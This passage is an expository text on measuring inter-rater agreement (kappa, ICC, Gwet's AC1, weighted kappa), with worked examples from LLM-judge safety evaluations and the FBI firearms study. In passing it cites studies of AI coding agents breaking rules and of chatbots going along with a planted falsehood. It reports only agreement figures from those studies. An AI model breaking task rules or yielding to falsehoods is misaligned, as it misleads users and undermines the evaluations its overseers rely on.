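Planning the sample size in advance removes much of the scatter that lets selective reporting inflate coefficients. The number of items needed depends on the precision the team wants and on a guess at the true coefficient.

Anglin's tables give the number of items needed for a 95 percent interval of a given size around observed agreement. The figures here use the modified bootstrap. If the true agreement is 90 percent, an interval of ±10 percentage points requires 36 items, ±5 points requires 138 and ±2.5 points requires 547, so halving the interval requires about four times as many items. If the true agreement is 80 percent, ±5 points requires 243 items.

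These counts cover only the items that enter the calculation. To measure how often a judge catches unsafe responses, a team has to count only the responses that humans labelled unsafe. Getting 138 of those takes about 550 labelled responses if a quarter of the data is unsafe, and nearly 2,800 if 5 percent is.

A team that expects no disagreements can use the exact bound to choose its sample size. To show with 95 percent confidence that the disagreement rate is below 5 percent, it needs 59 items and agreement on every one. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, it needs 299.

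For kappa, a simple approximation treats chance agreement as known. With h for the half-width of the 95 percent interval:

n = 1.96² × p_o(1 − p_o) / (h² × (1 − p_e)²)

Solving the formula for h reproduces Bland's interval for the schoolchildren's smoking data. When p_o = 0.90 and p_e = 0.50, kappa is 0.80, and an interval of ±0.10 requires about 138 items. If both raters call 90 percent of responses safe, p_e rises to 0.82, and the same observed agreement and precision require about 1,070 items.

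*Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* (Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways to calculate a confidence interval for the one-way ICC, which also fits repeated measurements by a single device. The table gives the number of items needed for a 95 percent interval with an average total width of 0.2 or 0.1, using the exact method based on the F distribution.

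| True ICC | Width 0.2, two ratings per item | Width 0.2, three ratings | Width 0.1, two ratings | Width 0.1, three ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 103 | 67 | 403 | 267 |
| 0.80 | 54 | 36 | 204 | 140 |
| 0.90 | 19 | 13 | 61 | 43 |

Adding a third rating per item reduces the number of items needed but hardly changes the total number of ratings. At a true ICC of 0.80 and an interval width of 0.2, a study needs 54 items with two ratings each or 36 items with three, which is 108 ratings either way. The required number of items also depends heavily on the expected ICC. A team that expects 0.90 and plans for 19 items will get a much wider interval than it wanted if the true ICC is 0.70.

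The widths in the table are averages, so a study of the recommended size can easily end up with a wider interval. If the true ICC is 0.80, a team with two ratings per item needs 81 items, rather than the 54 in the table, to have a 90 percent chance of an interval no wider than 0.2.

If the true ICC is 0.90, a team that wants an 80 percent chance of showing that the ICC is above 0.80 needs 46 items with two ratings each. The simple normal approximation gives only 23, and Mondal and colleagues found that studies planned that way fall short of the intended 80 percent.

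## How the mix of items being rated changes the coefficient

Rating more items makes a coefficient more precise, but it still describes only the kind of items the team chose. Liljequist and colleagues define the ICC for a random sample of subjects from a particular population, so the same instrument can have a different ICC in another population. Kappa and Pearson's r also depend on the population. A new mix of items can change all three substantially even when the raters work just as carefully.

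### Every item gets the same label

Suppose two raters each mark all of 100 chatbot responses as safe. Observed agreement is 1. Chance agreement is also 1, because raters who use only one label cannot disagree. So kappa is:

kappa = (1 − 1) / (1 − 1) = 0/0

The coefficient is undefined when both raters label every item "safe." Their complete agreement does not justify a value of 1.00, because two people who clicked "safe" without reading would produce the same data. Pearson's r and the ICC are also undefined when every score is identical, because the scores have no variance.

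A single response can decide the result:

| Responses marked unsafe, out of 100 | p_o | p_e | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined |
| One, by both raters | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| One, by one rater only | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

Software packages treat 0/0 differently. In Python, scikit-learn's *cohen_kappa_score* returns a missing value (NaN, "not a number") with a warning. scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) added an option to replace NaN with any number from −1 to 1, so an analyst can now have an undefined kappa reported as 1.00. Perktold's (2012) *Source code for statsmodels.stats.inter_rater* divides by 1 − p_e without checking whether it is zero, so the statsmodels package also returns NaN. Tobyvee's (2026) Go package, *cohenskappa*, returns NaN and an error. Tobyvee chose not to return 0 because that would indicate no agreement beyond chance for raters who agreed on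 every item.

Packages for Krippendorff's alpha differ more in how they handle ratings that all fall in one category. In R, the tidycomm package has a test file, *test-icr_kripp_alpha.R*, that requires alpha to be 1 in this case. The Python library medkit raises an error instead. RCampus' *IRR Krippendorff's Alpha Data Quality Warnings*, a help page for grading software, warns that the system returns a value for identical scores but that it does not reflect meaningful reliability. The page also suggests checking whether the raters copied each other's scores. *Various Coefficients of Interrater Reliability and Agreement* (Gamer, Lemon and colleagues, 2026), the manual of the R package irr, does not specify a result for this case. Running irr, Python's krippendorff or any other package on ten pairs of ratings that all have the same label is the quickest way to find out what it does.

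How a paper handles undefined kappas matters most when it averages several. Suppose an LLM judge and a human score responses on ten yes-or-no criteria. On four criteria both give every response the same label, so kappa is undefined, and on the other six kappa averages 0.55. Leaving out the undefined values gives a mean of 0.55, counting them as 1 gives 0.73, and counting them as 0 gives 0.33. On Landis and Koch's scale, these means are "moderate", "substantial" and "fair" respectively. Undefined kappas appear in published tables, so a paper that reports an average should give the number of undefined values and the rule for handling them.

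If only one rater gives every item the same label, as Bland's observer C did, kappa is defined and equals 0. For such data the irr package prints a kappa of 0 but missing values for the significance test, as the worksheet *more on kappa* shows. Older software could omit kappa. Kurt (2007), in *SPSS doesn't calculate Kappa when one variable is constant*, described a case with 60 percent agreement in which SPSS printed no kappa, although the formula gives 0. A blank cell in a table of kappas can therefore mean that the raters agreed no more than expected by chance.

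### One label is rare

Safety evaluations often contain few items of the kind that matters most. In both of these samples, two raters agree on 90 of 100 responses:

| Sample | Both say unsafe | Only A says unsafe | Only B says unsafe | Both say safe | p_e | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Mostly safe | 0 | 5 | 5 | 90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

In the mostly safe sample, each rater marks 95 of the 100 responses safe, so chance would produce agreement on 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 of the responses. The raters' actual agreement was slightly lower.

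*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) calls such results a paradox and describes a second one, in which kappa rises when the raters use the labels in opposite proportions. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 responses, and rater A marks 60 as unsafe. If rater B marks 70 as unsafe, chance agreement is 0.54 and kappa is 0.13. If rater B marks only 30 as unsafe, chance agreement falls to 0.46 and kappa doubles to 0.26, although the raters now differ much more in how often they mark a response as unsafe.

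Other coefficients can lead to the opposite conclusion from the same data. Yarnold (2016), in *ODA vs. π and κ*, discusses a table in which two raters never both chose "negative" for the same item. Two published agreement indexes were above 88.8 percent, and two others, including kappa or its close relatives, were below −2.3 percent.

Kappa is negative in the mostly safe sample because the raters marked ten responses as unsafe between them and never chose the same one. If the labels are meant to find unsafe responses, the study gives no evidence that these raters can do it, though ten disputed responses are too few to show that they can't. A better study would include more responses that are likely to be unsafe.

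*Inter-Rater Agreement, Data Reliability, and The Crisis of Confidence in Psychological Research* (Button, Snook and Grant, 2020) gives a milder example. Two observers code whether each of 100 children cooperates during play, and they agree on 80. If each observer says "yes" for 50 children, kappa is 0.60. If each says "yes" for 80, kappa is 0.38, with a 95 percent interval from 0.13 to 0.62. Observers in the second case are tempted to report 80 percent agreement and dismiss kappa as unsuitable for their data. Button and colleagues would prefer that they clarify the definition of cooperation and repeat the coding with two new people.

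### Alternatives to kappa

The prevalence-adjusted kappa assumes that chance agreement between two labels is always 0.50, as if the raters had tossed coins. It simplifies to:

prevalence-adjusted kappa = (p_o − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2p_o − 1

The result is 0.80 for both samples of 100 responses. It is only observed agreement on a different scale, so it cannot show whether raters disagree about every unsafe response or their disagreements are spread evenly.

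With more than two labels, the equivalent is Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at 1 divided by the number of labels. It therefore depends on how many labels the analyst counts. If raters choose only three labels from a list of ten harm types and agree on 80 percent of responses, Randolph's kappa is 0.78 if the analyst counts all ten labels and 0.70 if the analyst counts three. Perktold's code can compute this coefficient, but the function that prepares the data drops unused labels by default. For the 100 responses that everyone marked safe, the coefficient is 1.00 if the unused label "unsafe" stays in the table and undefined if it doesn't.

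Unused labels also affect weighted kappa, because they change the distance between the labels on either side. On a five-point scale where nobody chose 3, tobyvee reports a correct weighted kappa of 0.93, while irr drops the unused label and returns 0.86.

Gwet's AC1, which *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) introduced as a more stable alternative to kappa, keeps the form of kappa but changes the chance term. For two labels:

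p_e = 2q(1 − q)

where q is the share of all labels, from both raters, that are "unsafe". This term is largest when the labels split evenly and shrinks as one label becomes rare, whereas Cohen's chance term grows. For the mostly safe sample, q is 0.05, p_e is 0.095 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / 0.905 = 0.89. AC1 is therefore higher for the raters who never agreed on an unsafe response than for the raters in the balanced sample, who get 0.80.

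To compare the coefficients fairly, one has to hold the raters' skill constant. Suppose each rater catches 90 percent of unsafe responses and correctly passes 90 percent of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. Observed agreement is then 0.82 at any base rate, and kappa is:

kappa = b(1 − b)(s + t − 1)² / (q(1 − q))

Here b is the base rate of unsafe responses, s the share of unsafe responses that a rater marks unsafe, t the share of safe responses that a rater marks safe, and q = bs + (1 − b)(1 − t) the share of all responses that a rater marks unsafe. The last row of the table shows two raters who don't read the responses and mark 5 percent of them unsafe at random.

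| Raters | Base rate of unsafe responses | p_o | Kappa | 2p_o − 1 | AC1 | Share of "unsafe" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 90% |
| Careful | 20% | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 69% |
| Careful | 10% | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 50% |
| Careful | 5% | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 32% |
| Careful | 1% | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 8% |
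| Guessing | 5% | 0.905 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 5% |

The guessers score higher than the careful raters on observed agreement, prevalence-adjusted kappa and AC1, and rank last only on kappa. This is the main objection to the alternatives to kappa, and simulations support it. Button and colleagues describe earlier work in which they simulated pairs of raters making yes-or-no decisions and varied the base rate, the raters' expertise and their bias towards one answer. They compared five coefficients with d-prime, a measure of how well a rater distinguishes items that have a characteristic from items that lack it. Kappa and phi (Pearson's r for yes-or-no data) tracked d-prime best. Percent agreement, AC1 and Scott's pi, a relative of kappa, did much worse.

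But kappa doesn't measure skill alone either. For the careful raters, it falls from 0.64 to 0.07 as unsafe responses become rarer, which is why some AI studies leave it out. The drop does reflect a real loss, because at a base rate of 1 percent only 8 percent of their "unsafe" labels are correct. However, readers can't compare kappas from two samples with very different base rates, and a team can raise its kappa just by balancing its sample. If a study collects equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses and reports 0.64, the same raters would get about 0.25 on ordinary traffic in which 5 percent of responses are unsafe. Balancing is still a sensible way to collect enough unsafe items, as long as the paper gives the base rates for both the sample and ordinary traffic.

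Agreement per category avoids much of this argument. For the unsafe category it is:

agreement on unsafe = 2 × both unsafe / (2 × both unsafe + disagreements)

Per-category agreement for "unsafe" is the share of "unsafe" labels that the other rater matched. The balanced sample gives 90/100 = 0.90 for unsafe and 0.90 for safe. The mostly safe sample gives 0/10 = 0 for unsafe and 180/190 = 0.95 for safe. Per-category agreement is not corrected for chance, so the paper should also print the four counts from the two-by-two table to let readers calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

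The choice of coefficient also affects how good an LLM judge looks. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six judges with human raters on legal search results and answers, which both scored from 1 to 4. They recommend Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses, when most ratings fall at one end of the scale. They argue that Krippendorff's alpha overstates chance agreement there. These are the values for three of the judges:

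| Judge | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | AC2, quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Prometheus2-7B | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

Much of GPT-4o's 0.78 comes from partial credit. Without it, no chance-corrected coefficient could exceed the exact agreement of 0.56. The study measures the judges' accuracy only against human ratings, so it cannot show that the higher AC2 values are closer to the truth. An author who switches from kappa to AC2 should report both coefficients, because the changes in weights and chance correction have separate effects.

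### Items that differ a lot

For numerical ratings, the ICC rises with the spread of the items even if the raters' errors stay the same. With an error variance of 1:

| Real variance between items | Error variance | ICC | Standard deviation of the scores | Standard error of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 2.24 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 3.16 | 1.0 |

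The raters are equally careful in all three rows. Pearson's r also changes with the mix of items, and its expected value is close to the ICC when both raters' scores have the same spread.

A benchmark can have a high test-retest coefficient because the models in the study differ widely in ability. Suppose a rerun changes each model's score by chance, with a standard error of 2 points. In a study that includes both tiny old models and the newest ones, the real standard deviation between models might be 20 points, which gives a reliability of 400 / (400 + 4) = 0.99. Among a few leading models with a real standard deviation of 2 points, the same benchmark's reliability is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.50. The 0.99 is correct for distinguishing weak models from strong ones, but it is almost no evidence that the benchmark orders the top five reliably.

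If the error variance is the same in both groups, a reader can convert a reported ICC to a group with a different spread:

new ICC = 1 − (1 − reported ICC) × (reported SD / new SD)²

If a paper reports an ICC of 0.95 for models whose observed scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a reader comparing models with a standard deviation of 5 points can expect an ICC of 1 − 0.05 × (15/5)² = 0.55, assuming the same error variance.

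Choosing only clear-cut items has a similar effect. Suppose the true scores are normally distributed with a variance of 4, the error variance is 1, and the team selects items using an earlier, accurate rating.

| Items in the study | Real variance | Error variance | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Lowest and highest quarters | 7.4 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Lowest and highest quarters, which raters find easier | 7.4 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
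| Middle half | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.36 |

Removing the middling items raises the ICC from "good" to "excellent" on Koo and Li's scale. But the raters haven't improved, and they do badly on the items the team removed.

The mix of items affects labels similarly. If two raters each label 98 percent of obvious responses and 70 percent of borderline ones correctly, and each group splits evenly between safe and unsafe, kappa is 0.92 on the obvious responses and 0.16 on the borderline ones. An even mix of the two groups gives 0.54. A validation set built from blatant attacks and harmless small talk will produce a kappa near the top of that range.

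A wide range of items is appropriate when the instrument will be used across that range. A questionnaire for the general population, for example, should have its reliability studied in the general population. The problem arises when a study recruits, say, healthy volunteers and severely ill patients, and a clinic then uses the coefficient to interpret small changes among patients who are all moderately ill. A reviewer can check for this by comparing the mean, standard deviation and range of the study's scores with those of the group the instrument will be used on.

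### Reporting absolute error alongside the coefficient

The standard error of measurement is 1.0 in all three rows of the first table for numerical ratings, while the ICC goes from 0.50 to 0.90. When a paper reports both, readers can see whether a high ICC comes from small errors or from large differences between items. The formula standard deviation × √(1 − ICC) gives the standard error only if the standard deviation and the ICC come from the same sample. A standard deviation from a more varied group makes the error look larger than it is, and one from a less varied group makes it look smaller.

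When each item has two ratings, there is a way to calculate the error without the ICC:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of the differences / √2

Subtracting one rating of an item from another cancels the item's real value, so a standard error calculated from the differences doesn't depend on how much the items vary. If a judge scores five answers twice and the scores change by 1, −1, 0, 2 and −2 points, the differences have a standard deviation of 1.58 and the standard error is 1.58/√2 = 1.1 points. The minimal detectable change between two single scores is then 1.96 × √2 × 1.1 = 3.1 points.

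With several raters, the standard error comes from the analysis of variance. Liljequist and colleagues estimate the error variance in the one-way form with the mean square within subjects. In Shrout and Fleiss's example of four judges, this is 6.26, so the standard error is √6.26 = 2.5 points. Using only the residual mean square, 1.02, gives 1.0 point. The 2.5 includes differences in the judges' harshness, so it goes with the absolute-agreement ICC, and the 1.0 goes with the consistency ICC.

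The standard error can be low even when a judge doesn't distinguish between answers. If a judge gives every answer 10 out of 10, twice, the standard error is 0 and the ICC is undefined. Errors can also be smaller near the ends of a scale, because scores can't go past them, so a single standard error for the whole scale may be too low for items in the middle. A paper can address this by reporting separate standard errors for low, middle and high scores.

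Some coefficients can also be high when the ratings cannot reliably put the items in order. The Finn coefficient, which Gamer and colleagues recommend when the ratings vary little, compares the error variance with the variance of ratings spread evenly over the scale. On a six-point scale, evenly spread ratings have a variance of (6² − 1)/12 = 2.92. If the error variance is 0.25 and the real variance between items is 0.05, the Finn coefficient is 1 − 0.25/2.92 = 0.91, but the ICC is 0.05/0.30 = 0.17. The ratings are typically within half a point of the real value, but the items differ by only about a fifth of a point. The artificial testimony ratings, on which Ten Hove and colleagues' seven coefficients differed widely, also vary little, according to the irr manual.

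## Calculation errors in reliability studies

Even when a study has a suitable mix of items, its reliability coefficient can mislead because the analyst calculated the wrong quantity or described the right one incorrectly. Readers can seldom detect either error from the coefficient alone, since an ICC of 0.93 could describe the reliability of one rater's scores or of the average of nine raters' scores.

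### An average presented as one rater

The Spearman–Brown formula converts a single-rating ICC of 0.60 to 3 × 0.60 / (1 + 2 × 0.60) = 0.82 for the average of three raters and 9 × 0.60 / (1 + 8 × 0.60) = 0.93 for the average of nine. If a team reports the nine-rater value of 0.93 but one person rates the rest of the data, those ratings have a reliability of only 0.60.

Solving the formula for the single-rating value lets a reader undo the averaging. With R for the reported average-rating ICC:

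r₁ = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

| Reported average-rating ICC | One of 2 raters | One of 3 raters | One of 5 raters | One of 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Papers often don't say which form of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) they report. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items. On a 0–5 scale, they report an ICC of 0.957 for the students and 0.944 for the models. They define both the single-rating and average-rating forms in their methods section, but label the values in the results table only "ICC".

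Other figures in the paper suggest that 0.957, the ICC for all 12 raters, is an average-rating ICC. The ICC is 0.904 for the six men and 0.933 for the six women. A single-rating ICC for all 12 would normally be close to those two values, not above both. If they are average-rating ICCs, doubling each group to 12 raters with the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.950 and 0.965, and the reported 0.957 lies between them. The other two grading scales show the same pattern.

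If so, one person has a reliability of about 0.65 and one model about 0.74. The panel of people looks slightly more consistent than the panel of models only because it has twice as many members. On SummEval, a set of article summaries, the six models together have an ICC of 0.573, which corresponds to about 0.18 for one model.

A single-rating formula also gives the reliability of averages when its inputs are averages. Li and colleagues measured how well models match people by applying the single-rating formula to two columns, the people's average scores and the models' average scores. The result, 0.853, describes how well a panel of six models matches a panel of 12 people. Individual models reached only 0.596 to 0.816 against the people's average, and those are the relevant figures for a team that will use one model as its judge.

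### One rater scores higher than the other

A high Pearson's r can hide differences in spread as well as in harshness. Zaki, Bulgiba and colleagues (2013) illustrate this in *A Systematic Review of Statistical Methods Used to Test for Reliability* with invented data for ten patients, each with two blood pressure readings from the same machine. The first readings range from 110 to 135 and the second from 100 to 149, and individual patients' changes range from a fall of 10 to a rise of 14.

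| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.98 |
| Consistency ICC, single rating | 0.80 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC, single rating | 0.76 |

The patients rank in almost the same order on both readings, so r is nearly perfect. But the standard deviation is 17 for the second readings and 9 for the first, and this difference counts as error in both ICCs.

Zaki and colleagues use the same data to also criticise comparing the averages of the two sets of readings with a significance test. The averages differ by 5.3 points (p = 0.083). A non-significant difference is very weak evidence of reliability, though some researchers would take it as proof. Rises and falls cancel out in the averages, and a smaller study is less likely to find a significant difference, so measuring fewer patients would make an instrument more likely to pass.

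Liljequist and colleagues show how far the two forms of the ICC can drift apart. In their simulation the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the random error a standard deviation of 5, and they increase the differences between the raters' general levels:

| Standard deviation of the raters' levels | Consistency ICC | Absolute-agreement ICC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
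| 10 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The absolute-agreement ICC also depends heavily on which raters take part. With 20 subjects and three raters, 95 percent of the simulated values in the last case lay between 0.16 and 0.83.

Sometimes the choice of intraclass correlation form makes little difference. Liljequist and colleagues also reanalysed muscle recordings from an earlier study of ten people on three days, and the one-way, absolute-agreement and consistency forms gave 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72.

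With yes-or-no labels, a harsher rater is one who says "unsafe" more often. Suppose a human marks 50 of 100 responses unsafe and an LLM judge marks only 20, all of them among the human's 50. Pearson's r is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, prove that if each rater uses both labels, kappa is never further from zero than r. The two are equal when both raters mark the same share of items positive or when both coefficients are zero. They also show that Pearson's r, Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which papers often list side by side, are all the same number on yes-or-no labels. Reporting several of them therefore gives no more evidence than reporting one.

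### Quadratic weights on long scales

In weighted kappa with quadratic weights, the cost of a disagreement is the square of the distance between the two scores:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference observed) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

On a long scale, two randomly chosen scores are often far apart, so the disagreement expected by chance is large and small disagreements hardly lower the reliability estimate. In an extreme case, two judges could use every point of the scale equally often but always differ by exactly one point, so they would never give the same answer the same score.

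| Points on the scale | Exact agreement | Unweighted kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | −0.33 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0% | −0.11 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0% | −0.01 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

On the ten-point scale, two judges who never give the same score can have a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.94, which is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's labels. The calculation is correct, and 0.94 is a fair description if a one-point difference doesn't matter, but a poor one if a response passes at 7 and fails at 6. It is a mistake to apply these labels to a weighted value, because Landis and Koch wrote them for unweighted kappa, or to compare a quadratic value from a long scale with an unweighted value from a short one.

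The choice of weights has a smaller effect on kappa for real ratings, but it can still change the label given to the level of agreement. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, scored from 1 to 5 how far chatbots went along with a planted falsehood. A human expert reviewed 120 of the scores and changed 16. Kappa was 0.80 without weights, 0.92 with linear weights and 0.97 with quadratic weights. They report all three and use the linear value as their main result. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of how language models extract legal reasoning from court decisions, kappa for the quality of the legal language was 0.64 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights.

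Quadratically weighted kappa is almost identical to the single-rating absolute-agreement ICC, so authors using a scale with many points can report the ICC instead, along with the rate of exact agreement and the typical difference in points. Authors who prefer weighted kappa should choose the weights before seeing the results and state which weights they used.

### Repeated ratings counted as new items

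Suppose two raters each label 20 responses five times, and the analyst enters the result as 100 pairs of labels. Agreement is 90 percent with evenly split labels, so kappa is 0.80, with an approximate 95 percent interval of ±0.12. If the raters repeat their earlier labels each time, the study has only 20 independent pairs and the interval should be about ±0.26. Kappa is unchanged, but the reported interval is less than half as wide as it should be.

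Repeats usually add some new information, but less than independent observations would. The design effect, 1 + ρ(B − 1), measures this loss for B repeats with correlation ρ. Giovanny and colleagues scored 11 turns of each conversation after the falsehood appeared, and estimated a correlation of 0.61 between turns of the same conversation. The design effect is therefore 1 + 0.61 × 10 = 7.1, so the 5,500 turns they scored for each model provide about as much information as 775 independent ones.

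For this reason they compared the models by whole conversations, but they calculated the intervals in their results table as if the turns were independent. One model accepted the falsehood in 37.9 percent of turns, and the table gives an interval of 36.6 to 39.2. Widening it by a factor of √7.1 gives about 34.5 to 41.3. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because the 500 conversations per model are ten runs each of 50 combinations of topic and type of attack, at a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's answers. If the ten runs were nearly identical, the study has closer to 50 independent observations per model.

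Evaluations that use a checklist have the same problem, since a judge that misreads one response may score several of that response's criteria incorrectly. Rao and Callison-Burch advise resampling whole responses, with all their criteria, when calculating a bootstrap interval.

Repeated labels from the same rater can also raise the coefficient itself if the analyst counts them as extra raters. Suppose two LLM judges each label every response five times, and the analyst treats the ten labels as coming from ten raters. Of the 45 pairs of labels for each response, 20 compare a judge with itself and 25 compare the two judges. If each judge agrees with itself 98 percent of the time and with the other judge 70 percent of the time, average agreement over all pairs is 82 percent. If the labels are split evenly between two categories, this gives a kappa of 0.65, while kappa between the two judges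 is 0.40.

### Averaging and pooling across subsets

Many evaluations measure several things and summarise them in one coefficient. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by AI coding agents, compares LLM judges with human annotators on four measures. For the judge Gemini-3-Flash, kappa was 0.85 for file reading, 0.37 for following instructions, −0.01 for keeping the environment intact and −0.02 for exhausting resources. The table gives the average as 0.30, which Landis and Koch would call "fair", although the judge agreed very well with annotators on file reading and no better than chance on the last two measures, where violations were rare.

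Pooling all the items into one table has a different flaw. Suppose two raters label 100 responses to harmful requests and 100 to ordinary requests without reading any of them. They know which set each response comes from, so each rater marks a random 90 of the first set and a random 10 of the second as unsafe.

| Items | p_o | p_e | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
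| Ordinary requests | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Both sets pooled | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The raters agree no better than chance within either set. The pooled kappa is "substantial" because it counts their knowledge that the two sets differ as agreement beyond chance.

The study of grading scales contains a milder version of this problem. On its 0 to 5 scale, the ICC of the six models is 0.944 when all 150 items are pooled, but it ranges from 0.573 to 0.969 across the six source benchmarks, with an average of 0.82. For agreement between the people's average and the models' average, the pooled value is 0.853, while the average over benchmarks is 0.72 and the lowest is 0.517. Li and colleagues call this a "reliability illusion" and attribute it to the benchmarks with the clearest right answers, which dominate the pooled figure. Differences in average score between benchmarks would also raise the pooled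 figure.

Either summary is acceptable if the author says which one it is. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend that authors state the level at which they combined the data. For rubrics with more than a few criteria, they also recommend reporting the pooled value, the average over criteria and the agreement on each item's final verdict. The number of items in each subset should appear next to its coefficient.

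### Chance agreement as a pass mark: the FBI firearms study

Firearms examiners compare the marks on bullets to judge whether they came from the same gun, and courts have accepted their testimony for over a century. In a large study for the FBI, Ames Laboratory mailed examiners sets of bullets and cartridge cases, and later mailed some of the same sets again without telling them. Repeat judgments from the 105 examiners who stayed in the study long enough showed how often an examiner reaches the same conclusion twice. Examiners chose among six conclusions: identification, elimination, three grades of inconclusive, and unsuitable for comparison.

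The laboratory's 2020 report calculated each examiner's observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance (p_e). Observed agreement was usually higher, and a significance test gave p ≤ 0.0001. The report concluded that examiners "score high in repeatability".

Dorfman and Valliant (2022), in *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study*, accept the numbers and reject the conclusion. Exceeding chance agreement shows only that the examiners were not guessing every time. Cohen himself wrote in 1960 that it is trivial to know merely that kappa is beyond chance. The appropriate step was to finish the calculation and ask whether kappa is high enough. For bullets from different guns, observed agreement was 64.7 percent and chance agreement 28.0 percent:

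kappa = (0.647 − 0.280) / (1 − 0.280) = 0.51

In a simple model from Dorfman and Valliant, an observer sees clearly in some cases and guesses with the right frequencies in the rest, and kappa equals the share of cases seen clearly. For example, an observer who can make out the colour of 80 percent of light flashes and guesses the others has a kappa of about 0.80. On this model, a kappa of 0.51 means guessing about half the time, though real judgement does not divide so neatly into seeing and guessing. For evidence that can convict someone, Dorfman and Valliant regard a kappa below 0.80 or an observed agreement below 90 percent as grounds for doubt.

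Pooling the examiners makes even 0.51 look too favourable. The report also gives observed and expected agreement averaged over individual examiners, and the last column applies the kappa formula to those averages.

| Bullets | Observed, pooled | Expected, pooled | Kappa, pooled | Observed, average examiner | Expected, average examiner | Kappa from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same gun | 79.0% | 59.6% | 0.48 | 77.7% | 63.7% | 0.39 |
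| From different guns | 64.7% | 28.0% | 0.51 | 63.4% | 55.8% | 0.17 |

The drop from 0.51 to 0.17 is probably due to examiners' different habits. When the guns differ, some mostly answer "elimination" and others mostly "inconclusive". An examiner with a strong habit will repeat many answers whatever the bullets look like, and the pooled table counts that as agreement about the bullets. The 0.17 is only a rough guide, because Dorfman and Valliant did not have the individual data, and the kappa of two averages is not the average of the examiners' kappas.

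In fairness to the examiners, the study's designers appear to have chosen guns and ammunition that made comparisons harder than in usual casework, and some of the disagreements were between neighbouring grades of inconclusive. Merging the three inconclusive grades raises examiners' observed agreement with themselves to about 83 percent for both same-gun and different-gun sets. But with all six conclusions kept separate, two different examiners disagreed on 32 percent of same-gun sets and 69 percent of different-gun sets.

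### Two figures from different items

Observed agreement and kappa belong together only if the analyst calculated them on the same items. They often differ in practice because a judge can decline to answer or call a tie. Rao and Callison-Burch give a table of 100 invented judgements in which a human and a judge each choose "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess":

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items | Agreement | Kappa |
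|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out any item where either rater chose it | 70 | 0.714 | 0.416 |
| Count it as "unmet" | 100 | 0.700 | 0.394 |
| Keep it as a third label | 100 | 0.600 | 0.370 |

Each row is correct for a different question, and a paper may report any of them, but taking agreement from one row and kappa from another is an error. Reporting an agreement of 0.714 with a kappa of 0.370 would suggest that chance accounts for a gap of 34 points, when the gap within any one row is at most 31.

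*Reliability without Validity*, the large comparison of LLM judges, appears to contain this error. For the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for which people have compared pairs of answers, *Reliability without Validity* reports an exact match of 0.849 with the human labels and a kappa of 0.511. It attributes the gap of 34 points to chance agreement on three balanced labels: A is better, B is better, or tie. But with three balanced labels p_e is about 1/3, and kappa would be:

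kappa = (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

Chance correction would therefore remove only about 8 points. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement that the two published figures imply:

p_e = (p_o − kappa) / (1 − kappa) = (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.69

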